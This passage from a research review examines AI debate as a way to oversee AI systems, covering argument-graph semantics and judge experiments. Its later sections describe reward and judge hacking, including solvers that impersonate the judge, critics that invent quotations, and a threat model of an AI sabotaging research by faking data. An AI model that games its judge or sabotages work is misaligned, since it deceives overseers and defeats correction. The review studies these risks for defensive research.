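Such a model could also show when a debate has made no difference. If the reviewer's prior beliefs predict the verdict as well as those beliefs and the debate together, the team has learned about the reviewer and not about the patch. Prior beliefs affect how much judges gain from AI debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved on consultancy by 15% for people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and by 5% for sceptics. A team that knew this could choose judges with different prior beliefs, or give less weight to verdicts that those beliefs predict.

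Records collected to correct judges can also be used to exploit those judges. The UK's AI Security Institute does not let researchers share transcripts like those from the 2026 trials with outsiders, partly because the transcripts often contain personal data. Another reason, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, is that conversations labelled with how far they changed someone's mind could be used to train more persuasive models.

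## Experiments: can language models recover and judge the structure of a debate?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the arguments and drew the argument graph themselves. An AI debate produces only a transcript. If the debates are long or numerous, a language model will probably have to turn each transcript into a graph, and the verdict will depend on how accurately it does this.

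### From transcript to graph

Researchers call this task argument mining. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the statements that belong to the argument and picks out the main conclusion. It then identifies the statements that directly support or attack the conclusion, and repeats this for each of those statements until every branch ends.

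The system ran on OpenAI models from 2025. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and got 81% of the links right, counting only arguments in which it had found at least two of the textbook's statements. It did much worse on two standard test collections. The table shows F1 scores for links, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links that the system found.

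| Texts | From raw text | With the statements marked in advance | Earlier trained system, from raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Student essays | 0.004 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

The raw-text scores exaggerate the failure because a statement counts as found only if its boundaries exactly match the annotators'. If they are off by one word, the system gets no credit for any link attached to that statement. But even when the system is given the annotators' statements, it scores only 0.23 on essays. The graphs also varied considerably from run to run, so the same transcript could produce different verdicts.

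*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on 16 argument-mining tasks, from finding arguments to labelling the relations between them. The best model, GPT-4.1, had an average F1 of 0.60 after seeing four examples of each task.

Attacks seem to be harder to recognise than support, which is a problem for Dung's graphs, where attack is the only relation. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, gave Gemini 2.5 models pairs of statements from student essays and asked whether the first supported the second, attacked it or did neither. Their best method had an F1 of 0.63 for support and 0.43 for attack. Only 42 of the 2,407 pairs were attacks, so the attack score is imprecise.

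In that method, two copies of a model debated, each arguing for one of the two most likely labels, and a stronger model judged. Debating every pair gave an average F1 over the three labels of 0.561, below the 0.578 that the stronger model achieved alone. Debating only the 14% of pairs on which the first model was unsure raised the average to 0.585. Baba and Chudziak chose the cut-off for "unsure" on the same pairs they tested on, so a gain this small may be luck.

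Newer models will probably score higher, but that won't show which graph is right. The scores measure agreement with annotators, and even the experts in Cramer and Guillaume's survey disagreed about which attacks were mutual.

A system's design can also settle such questions before any semantics is applied. Pirozelli and colleagues rule out cycles in the graph because a premise should not rest on its own conclusion. This makes sense for support, but two arguments can attack each other, as Dung's two arguments about Nixon do. A graph without cycles has to drop one of the attacks or merge the arguments. Ruling out cycles therefore removes the cases where grounded and preferred semantics differ.

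### Ranking arguments without a graph

A model could also read a debate and judge the arguments directly. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. The models were given each debate as a plain numbered list of arguments and ranked the arguments by strength. The researchers compared each ranking with the one that QuAD, the gradual semantics described earlier, produces from the debate's true graph when every argument starts with a strength of 0.5.

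The experiment used 19 short online debates, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, which have 39, 33 and 11 arguments. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings have the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With a simple instruction, the average correlation was 0.11 on both sets. With worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 0.46 on the short debates and 0.35 on the play.

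Part of this success came from presenting the arguments in the order of the conversation. When Llama 3 70B received them in a different order, with the same attacks and supports, its correlation under the best prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the short debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

Even a perfect reader might not score 1. Every argument that nobody attacks or supports keeps its starting weight of 0.5, so a debate probably contains many ties, and the order among tied arguments is arbitrary. The models date from 2024, and larger versions of Llama did better than smaller ones in the same study, so the scores are more useful as a record of what models could do then than as an estimate of what current models can do.

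Sanayei and colleagues also asked the models to write out the graph. With worked examples, the models recovered the links with an F1 of 0.71 on the short debates and up to 0.59 on the play. Once a program has the links, it can compute QuAD exactly, so it would be better to use the language model only to judge the relations between arguments.

### Why agreement between judges is not correctness

Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, divide the work in this way. A judge model reads two arguments at a time and scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the first attacks the second. It does this for every ordered pair, which takes 1,560 judgements for 40 arguments. A fixed rule then computes each argument's strength:

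strength(a) = (1 + β × the sum of d(c, a) × strength(c)) / (1 + α × the sum of w(b, a) × strength(b))

Here w(b, a) is the score for b's attack on a, and d(c, a) measures how well c defends a by attacking a's attackers. To get d(c, a), the program multiplies w(c, b) by w(b, a) for each argument b and adds up the results. In the main experiments, α is 1 and β is 0.6. All strengths start at 1. The program then repeats the calculation until the strengths settle, each time moving them 90% of the way to their new values.

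Without the defence term, and with attacks of full weight, this is the h-categorizer. The defence term changes the result for the patch graph considerably. C and E have strength 1, and B and D have strength 0.5. A has two attackers of strength 0.5 and two defenders of strength 1, so its strength is (1 + 0.6 × 2) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.1.

A now ranks above C and E, which nobody attacked. This breaks one of the principles that Misra and colleagues set for such rules, although their rule failed only 0.3% of the comparisons they checked on small artificial graphs. If a critic raises ten objections and the proponent refutes them all in the same way, A's strength rises to 7 / 6, or about 1.17. A proponent could therefore gain under GRASP by planting bad objections, whereas under the h-categorizer a critic gains by raising them.

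The main experiment covered 50 debate topics. Language models wrote either 40 separate arguments on a topic or a ten-turn debate. Six other models then judged the arguments: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 Chat, Llama 4 Scout and MiMo-V2-Flash. The table shows how much pairs of judges agreed, measured as the share of argument pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

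| Method | Separate arguments | Ten-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge ranks the arguments directly | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| The same, after reading a definition of structural strength | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Each judge scores pairs and GRASP ranks the arguments | 0.62 | 0.63 |

When judges ranked individual arguments directly, two judges agreed on the order of about 67% of pairs. GRASP raised this to 81%. One argument for requiring search warrants ranged from 5th to 20th place in the direct rankings, but under GRASP five judges put it first and one put it second.

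This improves consistency, which matters because a verdict that depends on which model is judging is hard to defend. But agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, since judges who all ranked the arguments alphabetically would agree perfectly. GRASP adds up dozens of scores for each argument, which partly cancels out one judge's random errors but not the mistakes that all the judges make, and those shared mistakes increase agreement.

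GRASP may make this kind of mistake. Its rankings correlate at about 0.96 with those produced by adding up the attack scores against each argument and putting the least attacked first. An argument can attract few attacks because it is sound or because it is irrelevant. In a debate on giving young people's votes extra weight, one argument was that blockchain voting platforms could securely handle votes of different weights. All six judges' GRASP rankings placed it in the top three of 40, but when the same judges ranked the arguments directly, they put it between 17th and 39th. Misra and colleagues present such cases as successes for GRASP, but the direct rankings look more sensible here, because the argument gives no reason to weight the votes.

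Misra and colleagues also checked the attack scores against human-written rebuttals, using 12 pages from a debate website that pairs each point with a rebuttal. Five of the six judges were the same as before. The true rebuttal had an average attack score of 0.76, against 0.38 for the other arguments on the page. A judge scored the true rebuttal higher than a randomly chosen other argument about 83% of the time, but the true rebuttal was the strongest attacker of its point only 23% of the time. The judges were not necessarily wrong in the remaining 77% of cases, because some of the other arguments may also be genuine attacks.

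The average of 0.38 is more worrying. A page has about 25 arguments, so each one receives a total attack score of roughly 9 from arguments that nobody wrote as a reply to it. The actual rebuttal contributes only about 8% of the total. If GRASP's ranking mostly follows the total, many weak attacks can outweigh a decisive rebuttal.

GRASP's scores also did not predict which side people found more convincing. In 6,967 online debates with audience votes, the correlation was −0.009. The higher-scoring side won 49.3% of the debates in the test portion, while always picking the side against the motion would have been right in about 59% of the full set. Misra and colleagues conclude that structural strength and persuasiveness are different things. They may well be, but the graphs in this test came from RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that detects contradictions, rather than from the six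 judges, so the result could simply reflect bad graphs.

Even a strong correlation with convincingness would not have shown that GRASP tracks truth. Testing that requires questions with known answers.

### Verdicts from a model's own arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, used claims with known answers. A language model writes its own arguments instead of extracting them from a debate. It writes one for the claim and one against it, and gives each a starting weight that reflects how sound it seems. In a deeper version, the model also writes an argument for and against each of those two. A program then computes the claim's strength and labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

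The program uses DF-QuAD, a revision of QuAD. It combines the attackers into a single number, 1 minus the product of (1 − strength) over all of them, and does the same for the supporters. With w as the claim's starting weight,

- if support is larger, strength = w + (1 − w) × (support − attack);
- if attack is larger, strength = w − w × (attack − support);
- if they are equal, strength = w.

This removes the jump that a nearly worthless supporter caused under QuAD, and A stays at about 0.28.

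The researchers tested seven models on 500 claims from each of three sets, covering common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine. They also tested GPT-4o on the medical claims. Half of the claims in each set were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives the plain average over the 22 combinations of model and claim set, and GPT-4o's results.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o, medical claims |
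|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 67% | 85% |
| Ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 | 66% | 82% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 69% | 85% |
| One argument each way, claim starts at 0.5 | 61% | 74% |
| One argument each way, claim starts at the model's confidence in it | 67% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as ordinary prompting. That holds only for the last row, where most of the accuracy seems to come from the model's confidence in the claim. Using that confidence alone gives 66% accuracy, and adding the arguments raises it to 67%. When the claim starts at 0.5, the verdict depends only on which of the two arguments the model rates higher, and accuracy drops to 61%.

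Their opening example shows that the arguments may contribute little to a claim's final score. The claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporting argument with weight 0.85 and an attacking argument with weight 0.70, and its final score is 0.75. Under the DF-QuAD formula, its starting score must have been about 0.71, so the two arguments together raised it by only about 0.04.

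The method does offer a verdict that people can contest. A user can change an argument's weight or add an argument, and the program recomputes the result. Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening or adding an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and that doing the same for the other side never raises it. In one case, the model had wrongly judged a claim false because of a fallacious objection. When the user lowered that objection's weight from 0.9 to 0.5, the verdict changed to true.

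There is no such guarantee about how a chatbot will respond to a correction. But the guarantee covers only the direction of the change, so a user who wrongly lowered the weight of a sound objection could just as easily overturn a correct verdict.

The later paper *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) allows any number of arguments on each side, uses rewards based on the semantics to train the model that writes them, and adds "uncertain" as a possible verdict.

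### One wrong edge in the patch debate

Suppose a system's only mistake in analysing the debate over the patch is to label E, "The log shows that they ran", as a reason for A instead of an attack on D. This is an easy mistake, because evidence that the tests ran sounds like a reason to deploy. A system like that of Pirozelli and colleagues could not correct this mistake, because it excludes links between statements at the same level. Once it has attached both D and E to A, it cannot record that E answers D.

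| Rule | A in the correct graph | A after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded semantics | in | out |
| GRASP, attacks of weight 1 | 1.1, ranked first | 0.64, ranked fourth |
| DF-QuAD, all weights 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The misreading turns the result against A under grounded semantics and GRASP, because D now goes unanswered. Under DF-QuAD, A's strength rises instead, because the support A gains from E outweighs the damage from a stronger D. The direction of the error therefore depends on the rule as well as on the misreading.

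Missed links are more likely to make the verdict wrong as a debate grows. Suppose argument A faces two objections, each answered by one reply, and a system finds each attack independently with probability 0.7 and never invents one. Under grounded semantics, the system wrongly rejects A if it records an objection but misses the reply, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each objection. It therefore reaches the right verdict on A with probability 0.79², or 62%. With ten answered objections that falls to 9%, and even a system that finds 95% of attacks would be right only 61% of the time.

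A system can also miss an argument. Freedman and colleagues' method generates only one objection to the claim, so it might produce B and omit D.

Starting weights are another source of error, and they are a problem in the patch graph because it contains no positive reason for A. Under DF-QuAD, A can therefore never rise above its starting weight, however well the proponent answers the objections. If the answers are perfect, A keeps its starting weight of 0.5, as it did under QuAD, and Freedman and colleagues would classify the claim as false. *MArgE* (2025), which extends their method to arguments from several models, would classify the same claim as true because its cut-off is 0.5 or above.

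People can correct some of these errors if they can see the graph. In *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts arguments from documents and proposes links for the user's working graph, but a link counts only after the user accepts it. The original extraction stays unchanged, so users can compare it with their own version. Four professionals tried the system, which is enough to learn how people use it but too few to tell whether they catch the important errors.

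Wrong rejections should be easier to catch than wrong approvals. If the program rejects A because nobody answered D, the reviewer can look up D in the transcript and will probably find E next to it. But suppose nobody showed that the tests ran, and the system fails to record that D attacks A. The program then approves the patch and explains that C answers B. That explanation is true, but to find the error, the reviewer would have to look for an objection it leaves out.

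## Experiments: does AI debate lead judges to the right answer?

Researchers test whether AI debate leads human or AI judges to the truth by staging debates on questions whose answers the researchers know and counting correct verdicts. Even a perfect argument graph would not show whether the judges end up believing the truth. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, where the AI system has no opponent. In many of them, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

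The early experiments mostly used hard reading questions about short stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not significantly help judges answer these questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Debate then helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the story and found that debate between language models helped judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that training a model to win such debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. Kenton and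 colleagues (2024) got mixed results when they tried debate without a hidden text. In the earlier experiments, debate had helped mainly by giving judges information they lacked.

### People's answers before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no hidden text and relied instead on the debaters knowing more than the judges. The questions covered ten technical topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers, with ten pairs of statements on each. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it funded research and then gave up. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn.

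The five versions of the experiment had 507 participants. Each chose a statement, rated their confidence, read a single debate or consultancy, and answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged a debate alone, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The rise of 16 points probably overstates the effect of debate. Participants overall averaged 48.5% correct before any debate, so this group's lower starting score was bad luck and would probably have risen somewhat without debate. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people ending with the right answer. Random guessing would produce at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time.

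Two other groups also read a debate alone before discussing it. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Weighted by apparent size, the three groups together rose from about 48% to 59%, which is well above chance. A gain of about ten points is therefore a safer estimate.

Answers that people were confident in after the debate were more likely to be correct. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and investigate the rest. But rewarding debaters for confident verdicts might make confidence a less reliable signal, because debaters would learn to make people confident even when the answer is wrong.

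Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate had not covered. These people answered correctly 58.4% of the time, and the researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the evidence is thin. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the debate may not have helped them with the related statement.

### When judges already hold strong views

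People had heard little about most of those topics, but many have firm opinions about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judged several factual claims, such as that homemade masks block particles less well than surgical ones. The judges could question the debaters and consultants, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

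| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised both mainstream judges and sceptics by 7 points, whereas consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics somewhat better. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore larger among mainstream judges, even though they learned no more from debate than sceptics did.

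Among mainstream judges, debate's whole advantage over consultancy, where a lone advocate argues for one answer, was that judges abandoned correct answers less often. They switched from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions under either method, but from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time.

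Debate also made judges' confidence less misleading, but not enough to make it trustworthy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

### Model judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues ran their debates past language models too. The table shows judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

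| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people more reliably than weaker AI models. The gains support this, but every model except Gemma ended up far more accurate than the human judges. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could add little information and could easily make their answers worse. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, where judges could not see the story or know the answer in advance, people judged more accurately than models.

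To imitate mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in this condition from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model weighed these conflicting instructions, so they are weak evidence about how models revise their own beliefs.

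### When a critic is worth hearing

AI judges sometimes benefit from debate when they can see the whole problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. Their follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics.

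The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the "solution only" column, the judge saw the proposed solution without any further argument.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
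| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Debate clearly helped in the first three rows. In mathematics, most of its lead over consultancy came from consultancy lowering the judges' scores. The gpt-oss judge scored as well with the solution alone as with a debate, and the smallest Qwen judge scored better with the solution alone. Consultancy is a reasonable stand-in for training without a critic, but a debate that beats it may still be worse than no argument at all.

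In the original study, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held for the gpt-oss judge on code. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. It started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

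Even the judges that improved may have been copying their critics. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, a measure of how often it labelled solutions correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap arises because critics err on harder problems, but a judge that follows its critic is only as reliable as the critic. The critics were free to agree with a correct solution and were not trained to win, so the experiment tested an honest second opinion more than adversarial debate.

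### Do replies matter?

In an argument graph, a reply can reinstate a claim, but in most of these experiments replies made little difference. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening statement, 94–99% of the verdicts stayed the same on the pairings where debate helped. Arnesen and colleagues tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side sees the other's. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so hearing both sides seems to have mattered more than hearing them answer each other.

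Rebuttals should matter more when the judge is weaker, because a stronger judge is more likely to be able to assess an objection without one. One training experiment supports this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from adding a rebuttal with their standard judge. But when they switched off the judge's reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than 50 words, the rebuttal kept it reliable for longer and raised the accuracy of the model being trained.

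### Juries

If judges make different mistakes, several judges should be better than one. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of seven is right 87% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same errors. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

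Carro and colleagues tested juries by combining the answers of people who had read debates. Under majority voting, the share of correct group answers rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the study. The percentages fit 72 groups, so the two final scores differ by only two groups. Individuals in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting added at most 4 points and most of the gain came from the debate.

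Discussion among the human judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models.

Conformity may explain the difference. In seven-judge panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. But each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

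*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, outside debate, adding more votes from the same model barely improved accuracy, and mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent. Training debaters against a jury would make this problem worse, because they would gain most from the errors that most of its members share. Carro and colleagues used fixed debaters that were not trained against any jury, so their results provide little evidence about this danger.

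### Training against a judge

When a judge's verdict is the reward, a model can raise its reward without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems with an AI judge's approval as the only reward and no critic. With one small judge, approval on test problems rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. In another run, a stronger judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, an error that a critic could refute in one line.

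Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled to a lesser degree. The gap in ability between the judge and the model in training did not clearly predict how soon hacking began, although Wang's 12 combinations of model and judge were too few to separate the effect of this gap from that of the judge's own ability.

Kenton and colleagues added a critic by training one model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as a fixed judge and voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

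Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. More importantly, the critic kept accuracy steady for much longer after the peak, whereas without one it declined as the solver learned to fool the judge. This matters because nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked on questions without known answers, so a method that depends on stopping training at the right moment is of little use there.

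The solver that trained alone learned a crude trick of inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Under debate, the solver did not develop these habits.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Even then, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to quibble over the wording of problems, because it received no reward for agreeing. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to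 judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

They describe similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and when most solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few honest ways to win.

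The solver can become more accurate even while the critic misleads the judge, because the solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and spurious objections lower these rates to 50% and 20%. The judge still accepts right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A developer who uses debate only to train the solver could tolerate such a critic, but a reviewer who relied on the verdicts would reject half of all good patches.

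Kenton and colleagues also rewarded an honest critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. In this setting, finding the truth was easier than convincing the judge of it with a sound argument.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any model. For each question they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, had a judge score every combination, and calculated what would happen if the solver and the critic could each choose their best attempt from a growing number. On programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the decline.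 Letting the critic choose its most damaging critique made no measurable difference.

In preliminary runs, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that using a fixed critic did no better than using none. The two results may be compatible, as Gould and colleagues suggest, because choosing the best of 20 attempts puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which a solver can learn what a fixed critic misses. Gould and colleagues' main results also rest on only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

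### What judges believe about each argument

All these experiments record verdicts, and several also record the judge's confidence. None reports how strongly the judge believed each argument, or which arguments the judge thought counted against which others. The closest measure is the score in the Arcadia Alignment study, which the researchers interpret as the judge's belief that the solution is correct. In the code patch example, that would be only the judge's belief in A.

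As in the experiments on argument graphs, a verdict alone doesn't show why a reviewer reached it. Suppose two reviewers both reject the patch with 70% confidence. One assigns only 0.2 probability to E, the claim that the log shows the tests ran, so someone should ask what is wrong with the log. The other assigns 0.9 to E but no longer believes D, and may only need a reminder that the reply succeeded.

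Recording how strongly judges believe each argument would also show why debates fail. If debaters refute only 60% of false arguments and judges accept every sound refutation, 40% of false arguments survive. The same share survives if debaters refute every false argument but judges accept only 60% of the refutations. The first problem calls for stronger debaters and the second for better judges. Researchers who know the true answers could also check the individual arguments, then measure how often debaters refute false ones and how often judges accept sound refutations.

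The same data would help to explain judge hacking. A long critique might win because the judge believes its false objections, in which case a good rebuttal could help. It might also win because its length gives the judge a general impression that something must be wrong. The judge would then reject the solution while disbelieving every objection to it, so a rebuttal would have nothing left to refute. If the judge were copying the critic, its belief in the solution would follow the critic's stance whatever reasons the critic gave.

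When a jury decides, there is another reason to ask each member about each objection as well as the verdict. Suppose either of two objections, B and D, would be enough to reject a patch. One reviewer believes only B, another believes only D, and a third believes neither. Two of the three reject the patch, even though a majority disbelieves each objection. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. If each reviewer independently assesses each objection correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote on the verdict accepts a good patch 49% of the time, while separate votes on B and D accept it 61% of the time. When one of the objections is sound, the vote on the verdict rejects the patch 89% of the time and the separate votes reject it 83% of the time. Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and a team can only choose between them if it records each reviewer's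 judgment on each objection.

Asking judges about every argument takes time and may change their verdicts, since having to consider each objection separately may make them think harder than usual. Experimenters could test for this by asking a random half of the judges and comparing the two groups' verdicts.

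## What a formal model would have to show before oversight could rest on it

A judge's beliefs about each argument can explain a verdict already known to be wrong. Oversight also requires a reason to trust verdicts on questions whose answers nobody can check. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes what would provide such a reason, and therefore where a model of the judge could help.

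### Where the safety case depends on judges

Buhl and colleagues imagine a company that uses an AI system for its own AI research. The system works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger they analyse is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by faking data. The company uses debate to train the system to be honest. The argument that this is safe enough has four key claims.

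| Key claim | What a model of the judge could contribute |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters to a point where neither could gain much by playing differently | little, since this depends on the training |
| At that point, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases | evidence about when judges reward wrong answers |
| The error rate stays low during deployment, because training continues | a warning when new debates differ from the ones that tested the model |
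| The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate | an estimate of the error rate |

The error rate matters because sabotage may require several bad actions. If the system takes 1,000 actions before each reset and 1% of them are bad, it takes ten bad actions on average, so the company is safe only if effective sabotage requires many more than ten. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, since nobody can tell which errors the judges miss.

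Judges matter most to the claim that good play leads to few mistakes. Developers can't check the system's answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imagined process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every line. Proofs about protocols such as the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues address whether debate can match this process with feasible resources. They don't show that the process itself finds the truth, which depends partly on the judges.

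In the sketch, an AI model simulates the human judges. The safety case therefore has to show that systematic error is limited both in people's judgements and in the simulation of them, while random errors should average out over training. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence about the human judges, but Buhl and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much error is tolerable. Results from mathematics may not carry over to fields where answers are harder to check, and people may have biases that researchers haven't discovered.

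A formal model could help here if it explained errors in terms that apply across subjects. For example, judges might often keep believing a claim after its only defence has failed, both in mathematics, where researchers can measure the error, and in AI research, where they can't. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses how to strengthen debate protocols against such errors. One option in the safety case sketch is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, but then somebody has to predict which questions those are.

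### Three uses that need different evidence

A team could use a formal model simply to show the judge the argument graph. The judge still decides, so the model doesn't have to predict anyone's beliefs. The team needs a randomised trial showing that judges who see the graph reach the right answer more often than judges who spend the same time on the transcript alone. Some graphs should contain a planted mistake, such as a missing attack from D on A, to test whether judges notice. The trial should also measure judges' confidence, because extra material can make their confidence less accurate. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who saw arguments had a worse Brier score for their final answers than those who didn't (0.376 against 0.329).

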